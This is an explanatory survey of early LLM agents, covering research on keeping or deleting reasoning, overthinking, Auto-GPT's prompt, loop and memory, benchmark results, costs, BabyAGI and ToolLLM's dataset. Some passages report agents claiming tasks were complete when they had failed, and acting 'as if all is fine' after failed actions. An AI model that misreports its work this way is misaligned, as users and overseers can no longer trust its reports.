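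*DeepTool* (2026) also reports that a model reasoning with tools did better on all seven benchmarks when it kept its earlier thoughts than when it kept only the tool outputs. Without the thoughts, it had to work out constraints and partial conclusions again, and errors built up in tasks where it had to solve a problem and then verify the solution.

### When old thoughts are idle

Agents do not always need to keep every thought. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) let an agent think before each action. Once the action was complete, the scaffold deleted the 80% of reasoning paragraphs whose words were most predictable, as scored by a second, smaller model. It kept all actions and observations in the transcript.

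The agent, which ran on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised its average score on 260 long tasks slightly, from 69.9 to 71.8, while using 18.5% fewer tokens. Its score on security tasks rose from 47.8 to 70.7, but its scores on coding, office and web tasks fell by 2.2 to 6.4 points.

On a smaller set of 80 tasks, deleting all the old reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8, and security tasks again improved the most. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the security score by 20 points, nearly as much as deleting all of them, so the improvement can't depend much on which thoughts were deleted. These experiments show that an agent can often do without its old thoughts, but they are weak evidence that old thoughts are harmful in general.

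Wang and colleagues also stopped an agent partway through a task and changed only which parts of its history it could still see. The agent scored 0.872 out of 1 with its full history, and the same with only the latest reasoning. Deleting the latest reasoning reduced the score to 0.760, and deleting all the reasoning reduced it to 0.675. In another test, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, and clearing its later reasoning made no difference.

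A thought therefore seems to matter while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion. Once the agent has acted on it and the result is in a file or an observation, the original thought is usually replaceable, but the observations are not. When the researchers hid an error message the agent had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error again.

It is also hard to predict how much input deleting thoughts will save, because the agent may act differently afterwards. Deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens reduced total input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% reduced it by only 44.0%.

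Earlier thoughts may be even less useful in conversation than in tool use. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested how well the model Qwen3.8-Flash pursued a goal by talking to someone, with its earlier reasoning either kept or removed. Keeping the reasoning lowered the average score in three of four settings, including one in which the model tried to persuade the other party to donate money, and raised it only in bargaining.

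### When thinking makes an agent worse

An agent can also think about what would happen instead of acting to find out. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 4,018 trajectories from 19 models working on software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. They saw three recurring patterns. Some agents kept extending their plans while doing almost nothing. Some issued a series of dependent actions without waiting for the first result. Others ended the task without running anything to check their solution, because they had predicted that it would work or that it would fail.

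The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate each trajectory from 0 to 10 for this tendency, without telling it whether the attempt had succeeded. Its ratings agreed well with those of four human experts on a sample of 20. Higher ratings were associated with fewer solved problems, and reasoning models had ratings nearly three times as high as those of other models.

This correlation doesn't prove that the extra thinking caused the failures, because a difficult problem could produce both. OpenAI's o1 solved more problems at its high reasoning setting (29.1%) than at its low one (21.0%), but the high setting cost $1,400 and the low one $400. Cuadron and colleagues ran the low setting twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking rating, which solved 27.3% of the problems for $800. With three attempts, it solved 30.3%, slightly more than the high setting, for less money.

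Requiring thoughts can also hurt agents that talk to people. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and on a simulated phone assistant. When the models had to write a thought before every reply or tool call, scores fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. GPT-5 dropped from 50% to 42% on the airline tasks, or four tasks out of 50, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 37 points on retail and 38 on airline. The one improvement was DeepSeek-V3.1 on the airline tasks, from 54.2% to 58%. ReAct-style text prompts produced a similar pattern.

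Li and colleagues then split the agents' replies into single statements and counted how many gave the customer information, such as the available flights. Nearly all the models gave less information when they had to think first. A customer who doesn't hear about an option can't choose it, and the agent may then complete the wrong request. Most models also wrote shorter replies. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 1.24 long replies per task to 0.40. But the number of long replies hardly changed for GPT-5 or for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest losses, so shorter replies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

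Anthropic had found that thinking helped on the same benchmark a year earlier. It tested different models, and Claude could choose when to use its thinking tool, while the agents in this study had to think at every step. The problem also seems fairly easy to reduce, since performance improved across several families of models when Li and colleagues added an instruction to share relevant information with the user.

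## How does Auto-GPT pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions?

Like ReAct, Auto-GPT has the model write thoughts before each action, but it keeps going until the model gives a shutdown command or the user stops it. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, posted the code on 30 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). In the versions from that spring, most of the agent's behaviour comes from one long prompt, a list of about twenty commands and a short loop.

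### The goals and the prompt

The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. For example, a user could name an agent "BridgeGPT", give it the role "an assistant that finds facts about bridges", and set three goals: find out when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened and how long it is, save both facts to a file, and then shut down. In a later version, which Grootendorst walks through in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, GPT-4 could write these settings itself. Given a request for a vegan chocolate recipe, it created an agent named RecipeGPT with its own description and goals.

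The program inserts the settings into a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before everything else the model reads. Weng reproduces the text. After the name and role come instructions to decide everything "independently without seeking user assistance" and to prefer simple strategies that raise no legal problems. The numbered goals follow, and then five constraints:

- The model's short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files immediately.
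- If it is unsure how it did something before, thinking about similar events will help it remember.
- It gets no help from the user.
- It may use only the commands on the list.
- It should use subprocesses, which run separately from the main program, for commands that take more than a few minutes.

When a goal is unclear, the model has to guess because of the rule against user assistance. GPT-Engineer, another program of the time, instead listed the unclear points in the user's request and asked about them one at a time before writing any code.

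The next part of the prompt lists the commands, each with a name and a template for its arguments.

| Purpose | Commands |
|---|---|
| Using the web | `google`, `browse_website` |
| Handling files | `write_to_file`, `read_file`, `append_to_file`, `delete_file`, `search_files`, `clone_repository` |
| Working on code | `analyze_code`, `improve_code`, `write_tests`, `execute_python_file` |
| Delegating | `start_agent`, `message_agent`, `list_agents`, `delete_agent` |
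| Publishing and images | `send_tweet`, `generate_image` |
| Controlling the run | `do_nothing`, `task_complete` |

The `browse_website` command takes an address and a question, so it can return one fact instead of filling the model's prompt with a whole page. The `start_agent` command opens a separate conversation with GPT-3.5, a cheaper model than GPT-4, and gives it a simple task. This helper can only return text and cannot run commands.

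A short list of resources follows the commands: internet access, long-term memory, GPT-3.5 helpers and file output. The commands already imply most of these. Next come four rules for self-evaluation. The model should keep reviewing its actions, criticise its overall behaviour, reflect on past decisions, and use as few steps as possible because every command has a cost. In a 2023 walkthrough of the code, the newsletter sudoapps was unsure whether the rules about self-review improved the output, but thought the one about cost made sense.

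The prompt ends with the required format for replies. The model must answer only in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. BridgeGPT's first reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need the Forth Bridge's opening year and length.",
    "reasoning": "A web search should find a page with both.",
    "plan": "- search the web\n- read a good page\n- save the facts",
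    "criticism": "There is also a Forth Road Bridge. I must not mix them up.",
    "speak": "I will search for the Forth Bridge."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "Forth Bridge opening year and length"}
  }
}
```

The "speak" field is a summary for the user, which the program can read aloud. The other four fields under "thoughts" come before the command and serve the same purpose as a thought in ReAct.

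### One cycle of the loop

The scaffold builds a new prompt for every step. In simplified form, the code of April 2023 works like this:

```
history = empty; memory = empty
repeat:
    recalled = the 10 records in memory most similar
               to the last 9 messages in history
    prompt = system prompt + date and time + recalled
             + as many recent messages as fit
             + closing instruction
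    reply = model(prompt)
    command = read the JSON in reply
    result = run(command)
    add closing instruction, reply and result to history
    add reply and result to memory, as one record
until command is task_complete
```

The prompt ends with an instruction to choose the next command and reply in the required format. The developers put it last because the memories and messages before it can distract the model from this task.

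The scaffold also has to fit the prompt and the reply into the context window. It reserves 1,000 tokens for the reply, and it drops recalled records if they and the instructions before them exceed 2,500 tokens. It then adds past messages, newest first, until it reaches the limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, roughly the context window of GPT-3.5 at the time, the whole prompt can take up 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words. The "4,000 words" of short-term memory in the first constraint therefore overstated the space available, especially since the system prompt uses some of it.

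Because of this limit, the total input grows no faster than the number of steps. An agent that sends at most 3,000 tokens per step uses no more than 150,000 over 50 steps, compared with 467,500 for the 50-step ReAct run calculated earlier. But the model no longer sees most of what it has done.

The program first parses the model's JSON reply. Models often broke the format, so the program tries several repairs, which can include sending the faulty text to GPT-3.5 to fix. Weng notes that a lot of the code deals with parsing. The program then shows the user the model's thoughts and proposed command, and by default waits for approval before running it. Each command name corresponds to a Python function, which the program calls with the arguments from the reply. If the command fails, the error message becomes the result, so the model can see at the next step what went wrong.

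### How the memory works

The memory makes up for some of what drops out of the prompt. For each cycle, the program stores the reply and the result as one record, along with an embedding of that text. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a separate model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Auto-GPT used an OpenAI model whose embeddings contain 1,536 numbers.

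To find relevant records, the program embeds a query q and compares it with each stored vector m by their inner product:

q · m = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q₁₅₃₆m₁₅₃₆

These vectors all have length 1, so the inner product of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a query of (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against a record at (0.8, 0.6), and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 against a record at (0.8, −0.6). The program would recall the first record before the second.

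The query consists of the last nine messages, which cover three cycles of three messages each. The model has no command for searching the memory, so it can influence what is retrieved only through what it writes. This explains the odd constraint about remembering by thinking of similar events. If the model mentions an earlier search in its thoughts, those words become part of the next query and can bring back the record of that search. An early draft of the prompt instead gave the model commands to overwrite or delete memory entries by name.

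The design has some weaknesses even when the embeddings work well. The records of the last three cycles contain almost the same text as the query, so they are likely to rank near the top, although the prompt usually already includes those cycles as recent messages. Until the memory holds more than ten records, the search returns all of them. The memory therefore helps only when the search finds something older that no longer fits in the prompt.

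LangChain, the maker of a widely used toolkit for building agents, considered this memory one of the main differences between Auto-GPT and LangChain's own ReAct-style agents. Those agents passed the full list of steps to the model each time, which was impractical for the longer runs Auto-GPT was meant for.

The term "long-term memory" also overstated what the program kept between runs. According to the project's early README, *Auto-GPT*, the program stored its memory in a local file by default, but users could choose a database such as Pinecone or Redis instead. With every option except Redis, the program wiped the memory each time it started, so only the files the agent had written carried over to the next run. Users could also load their own documents into the memory, split into overlapping chunks. Shorter chunks left more room in the prompt for recent messages but gave the model less context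 from each document.

The version that Grootendorst describes added a short summary of past actions, which the model wrote and the program included in every prompt. Before the first action, the summary was just "I was created". The developers later removed the vector databases.

### Three cycles for a small research goal

The table continues the BridgeGPT example. It is an illustration, not the log of a real run, and it shortens the model's replies.

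| Cycle | New in the prompt | Plan | Criticism | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goals, with no memories or past messages | Search, read a page, save the facts | There is also a Forth Road Bridge | `google`, for the opening year and length | Links, including an encyclopedia page on the railway bridge |
| 2 | The first reply and the links | Read the page, save the facts | The search results alone may be unreliable | `browse_website`, with the page's address and a question about both facts | The bridge opened in 1890 and is 2,467 metres long |
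| 3 | The second reply and the two facts | Save the facts, then shut down | I have both facts, so more searching would waste steps | `write_to_file`, with both facts | A message that the file now exists |

In its fourth reply, the model would issue `task_complete`. The user never told it to search before reading a page, or which page to read. Those steps came from the plan, which the model rewrites in every reply. The scaffold does not keep the plan as a checklist or compare the command with it, so the model can issue a command that does not follow its plan.

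LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times* shows this in a real run. The company had rebuilt the program with its own toolkit and gave GPT-4 the goal of making a table of Boston Marathon winners for the five years up to 2022. In its second reply, the model wrote that it should stop searching and read a web page, but its command was another search. Once it had the results, it wrote three nearly identical files, then displayed the last one twice before finishing. The run took nine replies.

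The self-criticism achieved little. In seven of the nine replies, the criticism field contained only "None", and the other two had the same sentence about possible difficulty finding the right page. The finished table listed only the men's winners, and the model never mentioned this omission. Four of the plans included making sure there were no legal complications, an idea that came from the system prompt and was irrelevant to marathon times. This was a single run at a temperature that made the output fairly random, so another attempt might have gone better, but it shows that requiring a field only ensures that the model fills it in.

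### BabyAGI's task list

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm in Seattle, built BabyAGI at almost the same time. He told Fortune that he had seen people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for new businesses and wanted to automate the whole process. He shared a prototype, which a friend named BabyAGI, and then decided that it would work better as an agent for tasks in general. The simplified version he released had 105 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines.

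Auto-GPT's plan exists only as text in the model's replies. BabyAGI keeps an actual list of tasks in the program and splits the work among three prompts. The user provides an objective and a first task, and the program then repeats the following steps:

1. **Executing.** The program takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model with the objective and relevant results from earlier tasks. It stores the model's answer with an embedding, much as Auto-GPT does.
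2. **Creating.** A second prompt contains the objective, the task just completed, its result and the remaining tasks. The model replies with new tasks.
3. **Prioritising.** A third prompt asks the model to put the whole list in order.

For the bridge example, the first task might be to list the facts to find. The second prompt could turn that list into separate tasks for the opening year and the length, and the third could put those tasks in order. Each task needs three runs of the model, while Auto-GPT normally needs one run per command.

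LangChain's developers thought the task list might help on complex jobs because it keeps track of what remains to be done. They had noticed that their ReAct-style agents sometimes forgot the original objective after a few steps, though they called this impression anecdotal and did not measure whether a task list prevented it. Auto-GPT deals with the same problem more simply, by repeating the goals in every prompt.

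A more basic limitation of the original BabyAGI was that it had no tools. If a task was to look up the length of a bridge, the model could only write an answer from its training. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes the program as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". The model's only observations were its own texts, so it could create new tasks based on a made-up result. Other developers, including LangChain's, soon made versions that could act on the internet.

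Nakajima has since archived the original. In his later README, which appears in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, he credits it with introducing task planning as a way to build autonomous agents. In 2022, robotics researchers had already used language models to break instructions into steps, but BabyAGI's editable list made the idea easy for other programmers to copy.

### What Auto-GPT changed in ReAct's loop

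Researchers soon treated Auto-GPT as an example of a wider type of agent. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, define an Auto-GPT-style agent by five properties:

1. It receives only high-level goals and instructions at the start of a complex task, with no step-by-step guidance from a person.
2. It writes thoughts, reasoning, a plan and criticism for every action.
3. It can use various tools after seeing simple instructions and a few examples.
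4. It has a long-term memory and a way to retrieve information from it.
5. Adapting it to a new kind of task takes little more than defining the goal and describing the tools.

ReAct already had much of this, and Grootendorst describes Auto-GPT's reply format as an extension of ReAct. The table compares Auto-GPT with ReAct as Yao and colleagues used it for question answering.

| | ReAct | Auto-GPT |
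|---|---|---|
| Task | One question | Up to five goals, repeated in every prompt |
| Plan | Part of a thought, if the model writes one | Required in every reply |
| Self-criticism | Not required | Required in every reply |
| Past steps the model can see | All of them | Recent messages and up to ten recalled records |
| Delegation | None | Separate conversations with GPT-3.5 |
| Worked examples | Six for HotpotQA, three for FEVER | None |

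Auto-GPT's prompt describes the commands and the reply format. The main thing it leaves out is an example of a task being solved, which is the last row of the table.

Leaving examples out of the prompt made sense because users could give the program almost any goal, and Richards could not have written examples to match them all. Verma and colleagues' tests of ReAct suggest that poorly matched examples might not have helped much. A few full trajectories would also have taken up much of a 3,000-token prompt.

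When Yang and colleagues adapted Auto-GPT to the simulated shop WebShop and the household game ALFWorld, they first gave the model only instructions for the tools, and it did poorly. Adding a few examples improved the results significantly, so they used one to three in their tests, though they give no scores for the version without any. This is why their third property includes examples, even though Auto-GPT's own system prompt has none.

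## How well did Auto-GPT work, and why did it get stuck?

With GPT-4, Auto-GPT did about as well as a specially trained model in a simulated shop, and better than one in a household game. On a benchmark of everyday research questions, it solved about one in seven of the easiest questions and almost none of the harder ones. Runs often got stuck repeating a step, and even a small task could cost several dollars. The developers responded by having users lay out an agent's steps themselves, then gradually gave control back to the model.

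### The shop and the household game

Yang and colleagues gave Auto-GPT the first 50 WebShop instructions and 134 ALFWorld games as goals. For comparison, they ran small models trained to imitate demonstrations of each task. They also added the trained model's top-ranked next action, or its top five, to Auto-GPT's prompt and told it to use them only as a reference. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

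| Model | WebShop | WebShop, one suggestion | WebShop, five suggestions | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |
| Trained model alone | 22.7 | – | – | 30.6 | – |

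GPT-4 and the trained model effectively tied in WebShop, where GPT-4 made less than one more correct purchase per 50 tasks. GPT-4 was more cautious, though, and many shoppers would prefer no purchase to a wrong one. It bought something in 68% of tasks, and about 35% of those purchases were right. The trained model bought something in every task and was right 23% of the time. In ALFWorld, GPT-4 won 65 games to the trained model's 41, despite having 35 steps per game instead of 50.

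The other models did much worse. Vicuna, an openly available model, could not write replies in the required format. Claude and GPT-3.5 struggled when a task did not specify a detail, such as how to heat a mug before putting it on the countertop. Yang and colleagues suspected that examples of whole games would have helped, because their prompts demonstrated only the individual tools.

In the shop, the trained model's suggestions helped every model that received them, but a single random suggestion halved GPT-3.5's success rate to 6%. In ALFWorld, the trained model often got stuck, and in one game it went to the same cabinet over and over. GPT-4 ignored 85% of the suggestions and did slightly better than without them. GPT-3.5 often copied the repetitions, and its wins fell from ten games to four.

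### Questions on the open web

Both tests used closed environments with few possible actions. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested something closer to what Auto-GPT's users wanted, with 466 questions that are simple for people but take some work, such as finding how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of either. One of the paper's authors worked at AutoGPT.

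| | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 6.8 |

Auto-GPT's 0.4% at Level 2 means it answered one of 245 questions correctly. It took 11.7 minutes per question on average, slightly longer than people needed. Its small lead over GPT-4 at Level 1 may not mean much. On the 165 questions whose answers are public, Hugging Face reported 4.8% for Auto-GPT (eight correct answers) and 6.1% for GPT-4 alone (ten).

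The tools were useful, since GPT-4 with plugins did far better than GPT-4 alone. But the researchers chose suitable plugins for each question by hand, while Auto-GPT had to choose its own commands. Mialon and colleagues called Auto-GPT's results disappointing and suspected that the way it prompted GPT-4 was to blame. Later agents did much better on the public questions, reaching 64.8% in the tests in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

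### Why it repeated itself

Two weeks after the release, Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, described users' reports of agents still stuck in a loop after running all night.

Auto-GPT got stuck partly because its prompt had limited space. Suppose BridgeGPT, the example agent that researches the Forth Bridge, tries to open a page that fails to load, then spends several cycles on other pages. The failed attempt drops out of the recent messages, and the memory search may not retrieve it. The prompt then contains the same goal and no record of the failure, so opening the page again is a reasonable next step.

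Lost context can't explain every loop, because agents also repeat steps they can still see. In LangChain's run on marathon winners, the model wrote three nearly identical files within nine replies. Agents using models newer than those of 2023 also get stuck. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that agents made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. One agent announced at turn 71 that it was giving up, then repeated this instead of stopping.

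*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes similar loops on simulated websites. The researchers checked by hand that the site was working and that the agent was repeating an invalid action. Language models continue patterns in their input, which probably contributes to these loops. Each repetition makes the prompt look more like a transcript in which the same command comes next.

Xiao also blamed Auto-GPT's small set of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a task into steps that those commands could carry out. If no available command can do the job, trying again won't help, but the model may have no better option to propose.

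Unlike ReAct's scaffold, Auto-GPT's basic loop had no limit on the number of steps. Some developers still write loops without an effective limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. One program kept running as long as the model requested another web search, and the message history grew each time. The scan doesn't measure how often agents get stuck in practice, because it misses agents that get stuck for reasons not visible in the code. A step limit also only restricts how long a loop runs, and the task remains unfinished.

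### Why it missed its own mistakes

Auto-GPT's prompt asked for criticism in every reply, but the same model wrote the plan and the criticism in a single run, from the same information. If it had misunderstood the task, the criticism was usually based on the same misunderstanding. Xiao shows one step from VueGPT, an agent assigned to build a to-do list website with Vue, a web programming framework. It decided to start by searching for the latest version of Vue, and its criticism was "None".

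Auto-GPT gave the model the results of its commands, but the model often missed failures. In a September 2023 note on GitHub, the project's developers wrote that agents commonly fail to recognise when an action has not worked and "continue executing as if all is fine", which can lead to hallucinations, or invented facts. In Yang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 treated 86.6% of the games as complete but had succeeded in only 7.5%. With Claude, the figures were 79.1% and 8.2%.

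The memory could also preserve an invented fact. If BridgeGPT guessed the length of the bridge in a thought, the program stored the number with the rest of the reply, without marking it as a guess, and might return it to the prompt many steps later. By then, the page that contradicted it could have dropped out of the prompt.

Vague goals made both problems worse. An agent told to "grow an online business" has no clear point at which to stop, whereas BridgeGPT can stop once it has saved two facts to a file. The developers warn in their note that an agent should not change or expand its task without involving the user, but the spring 2023 prompt told the model not to seek the user's help.

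### How errors add up over many steps

Long runs are fragile even if each step usually works. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

An agent that can't correct its mistakes and gets each step right 95% of the time would finish only 8% of 50-step runs. At 99%, it would finish 61%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the way errors build up to compound interest in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), using the example of a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps. At that error rate, the agent's chance of getting every step right would be about 1.5 × 10⁻²².

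Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which the formula ignores. Suppose that a step goes wrong with probability e, and that the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors. The run then succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 8% without repairs to 61%. If it repairs 95% of them, the rate rises to 88%. Noticing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, though these figures ignore the extra steps that repairs take.

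One of Mialon and colleagues' transcripts contains a small recovery of this kind. The question asks for the colours of the object that hides James Bond and Pussy Galore at the end of *Goldfinger*. GPT-4, using a web browsing plugin, first searched for the colour of the "object". After reading a page, it searched for the colour of the parachute and correctly answered orange and white. Under the formula without recovery, a failure in the first search would have meant failing the whole task.

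An agent's errors also tend to cluster. An agent that makes no mistakes on half of its tasks but fails 10% of the steps on the other half has an average error rate of 5%. It would finish about 50% of its 50-step runs, compared with 8% if every step had the same 5% chance of failing, because its errors are concentrated in tasks it would probably fail anyway. Auto-GPT's loops were an extreme case. Once the agent was stuck, the next step was much more likely to fail too, so running it longer mainly increased the cost.

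### What a run cost

Xiao worked out the bill at OpenAI's prices of April 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for the version of GPT-4 with an 8,000-token context window. If a step fills the window with 6,400 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens, it costs

6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.192 + $0.096 = $0.288

Fifty steps would cost $14.40.

This estimate is on the high side. With the 4,000-token limit described earlier, a step would use at most 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which would cost $0.15, or $7.50 for 50 steps. Xiao gives no data for the claim that small tasks commonly took about 50 steps. LangChain's marathon example needed nine steps, which would cost $2.59 even at the higher rate.

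Agents cost more to run when they got stuck. Xiao estimated that one GPT-4 call took about ten seconds, so an agent left looping for eight hours could make 2,880 calls and cost up to $829. This is one reason that having the user approve each command, the default setting, was safer than letting the program run by itself.

Auto-GPT also couldn't save a successful sequence of steps as a function that the user could run again with a different input. A user who paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay about the same again for a Thanksgiving recipe, even though only the name of the holiday had changed.

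### Why the developers dropped the vector databases

Early Auto-GPT could store its memory in Pinecone, Weaviate or Milvus, databases designed to search very large collections of vectors quickly, but it produced very few vectors. At one record per ten-second cycle, it could add 8,640 a day. Collecting 10,000 would take about 28 hours of continuous running and cost up to $2,880 at Xiao's rate.

A computer can search that many records without a special database. Comparing a query with 10,000 vectors of 1,536 numbers each takes about 15 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second. Xiao reports that searching a million vectors by checking them one at a time took 2.7 seconds. Auto-GPT would have needed 116 days to produce a million vectors, though users could reach that number sooner by loading large document collections into its memory.

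Later in 2023, the developers removed all three databases and made a plain JSON file the default. This simplified the software but did not make the memory better at finding useful records. The developers wrote on GitHub that a memory system increases token use and may only improve results in long runs, so for some tasks it is not worth using.

### From a benchmark to user-drawn workflows

The developers also built a benchmark to test whether their changes helped. They used the plain success rate over repeated attempts, because the same agent could behave differently each time and changing one word of a prompt could have unpredictable effects. Most tasks had a time limit, so a capable agent could fail by being too slow. According to the note, if an agent passes a challenge 30% to 80% of the time, minor changes to the prompt can probably raise that above 95%. This seems optimistic for long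 tasks, where errors add up, but it may be reasonable for a benchmark's short challenges.

In September 2024, the company changed direction and introduced a service in which users build an agent by connecting blocks on a screen (Richards, 2024, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*). Each block performs one action, such as sending an email, running a language model or choosing between two branches. Richards promised "predictable execution" and said agents could run indefinitely in the cloud, starting work whenever a chosen event occurred.

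The platform uses "agent" differently from the 2023 program. Its agents are automated workflows, and some contain no AI. In the simplest case, the user decides the order of the steps in advance and a model only fills in some of them. This avoids several of Auto-GPT's problems. The workflow can't drift from its goal, and the user can run it again with a new input without paying for a model to plan the steps again. But someone has to work out the steps beforehand, which Auto-GPT was supposed to do itself.

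The company also released the new platform's code under a licence that forbids using it in competing products. Most of the code remained under the permissive MIT licence.

### The loop comes back

The company soon put model-driven loops back inside these workflows. In March 2025, AutoGPT's release notes listed better looping for the Smart Decision Maker, a block in which a model chooses what to do. The block also began returning tool results and a conversation history.

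The larger return came with a chat assistant, called CoPilot in the release notes and AutoPilot on the product pages. According to AutoGPT's *AutoPilot*, users can ask the assistant to do research, run their existing agents or build new ones from a description. In February 2026, AutoGPT connected it to the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The same release added a way to suggest a better goal when a request was vague or impossible. By April, AutoGPT was extending a tool that lets the assistant ask the user questions, a practice the 2023 prompt had discouraged. It also added long-term memory in a new form, a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people, things and events.

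Other changes address the old failures more directly. In its January release notes, AutoGPT (2026) introduced human review for blocks that need approval. In March, AutoGPT's *Import workflows from other platforms and enjoy a polished marketplace* (2026) announced a "circuit breaker" against endless retries of tool calls. Users could also limit AutoPilot to certain tools, and test an agent in a dry run that simulates its actions without sending emails or changing files.

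*Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026), AutoGPT's announcement covering May and June, addresses Xiao's complaint about paying twice for the same solution. AutoPilot can save a complex procedure as a reusable recipe after completing it. It also shows its plan before building a new agent, and users can see what each run costs. These announcements give no success rates, so they do not show how much more reliable the new loop is. The need for a circuit breaker in 2026 suggests that agents were still getting stuck.

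## How does ToolLLM train a model to use 16,000 APIs?

Auto-GPT's prompt listed about twenty commands, and the model had no special training in using them. ToolLLM uses a far larger set of tools and trains a model to use them. Qin and colleagues collected APIs from the RapidAPI marketplace, had ChatGPT write requests that need them and solve as many as it could, and then fine-tuned a small open model on the solutions. They named the dataset ToolBench and the model ToolLLaMA. For ChatGPT, they used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, to which OpenAI had recently added function calling.

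### Collecting the APIs

RapidAPI sorts its services into 49 broad categories, such as sports, finance and weather, and more than 500 narrower collections, such as database APIs. In ToolBench, a "tool" is a service that a developer publishes on RapidAPI, and it can contain several APIs. A weather tool, for example, might have one API for current conditions and another for forecasts.

For each API, the researchers downloaded the name, description, required and optional parameters, sample code and an example response. They wanted the model to learn to use APIs by reading this documentation, so that it could use a new one without further training.

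ToolLLM started with 53,190 APIs in 10,853 tools, but many were of poor quality. Its researchers first tested whether each API worked, then called it to get an example response. They dropped APIs that were consistently slow or that returned error messages or a web page's source code instead of useful data. This left 16,464 APIs (31%) in 3,451 tools. These did not stay reliable for long. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that only 44.4% of its calls to ToolBench's APIs succeeded.

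### Inventing requests to fit the APIs

Qin and colleagues picked a few APIs at a time and had ChatGPT write requests that would use them. This made it easier to cover the whole collection than starting with things people want and then looking for APIs that could help.

Each prompt contained the documentation for the chosen APIs and three sample requests from a set written by experts. ChatGPT replied with ten requests and listed the APIs each one needed. A request had to be at least 30 words long and need several APIs without naming them. It also had to include any details the APIs required, so ChatGPT made up street names, products and companies.

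The dataset has three types of request:

| Type | How the researchers chose the APIs | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| I1, one tool | Went through the tools one by one | 87,413 |
| I2, several tools from one category | Picked two to five tools at random from a category, with up to three APIs from each | 84,815 |
| I3, several tools from one collection | Did the same within a collection | 25,251 |

Choosing tools at random from the whole marketplace did not work, because most of the almost six million possible pairs of its 3,451 tools are unrelated. No natural request needs both a currency converter and a list of dog breeds, for instance. Tools from the same category or collection are more likely to be useful for the same request.

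Even so, some of the requests are strange. The prompt gives ChatGPT an example of a good request, in which a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw it a party, which requires cat facts, basketball news and a hotel. One of the experts' sample requests asks for cricket articles about the health benefits of sport and the chemical elements associated with exercise. These requests were made by starting with a set of tools and inventing a need for them, while people normally start with a need. A model trained on them probably learns more about combining calls than about what users tend to ask.

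The researchers removed requests for which ChatGPT had listed an API outside the chosen set. This filter did not catch requests with invented details that no API could use, such as a nonexistent address. Guo and colleagues later had three other language models assess 1,100 of ToolBench's test requests, and only 765 counted as solvable.

### Searching for a chain of calls that works

ChatGPT then tried to solve the requests by calling the real APIs. It received the chosen APIs as functions and, as in ReAct, wrote a thought before each call. Two extra functions let it end an attempt by giving a final answer or giving up.

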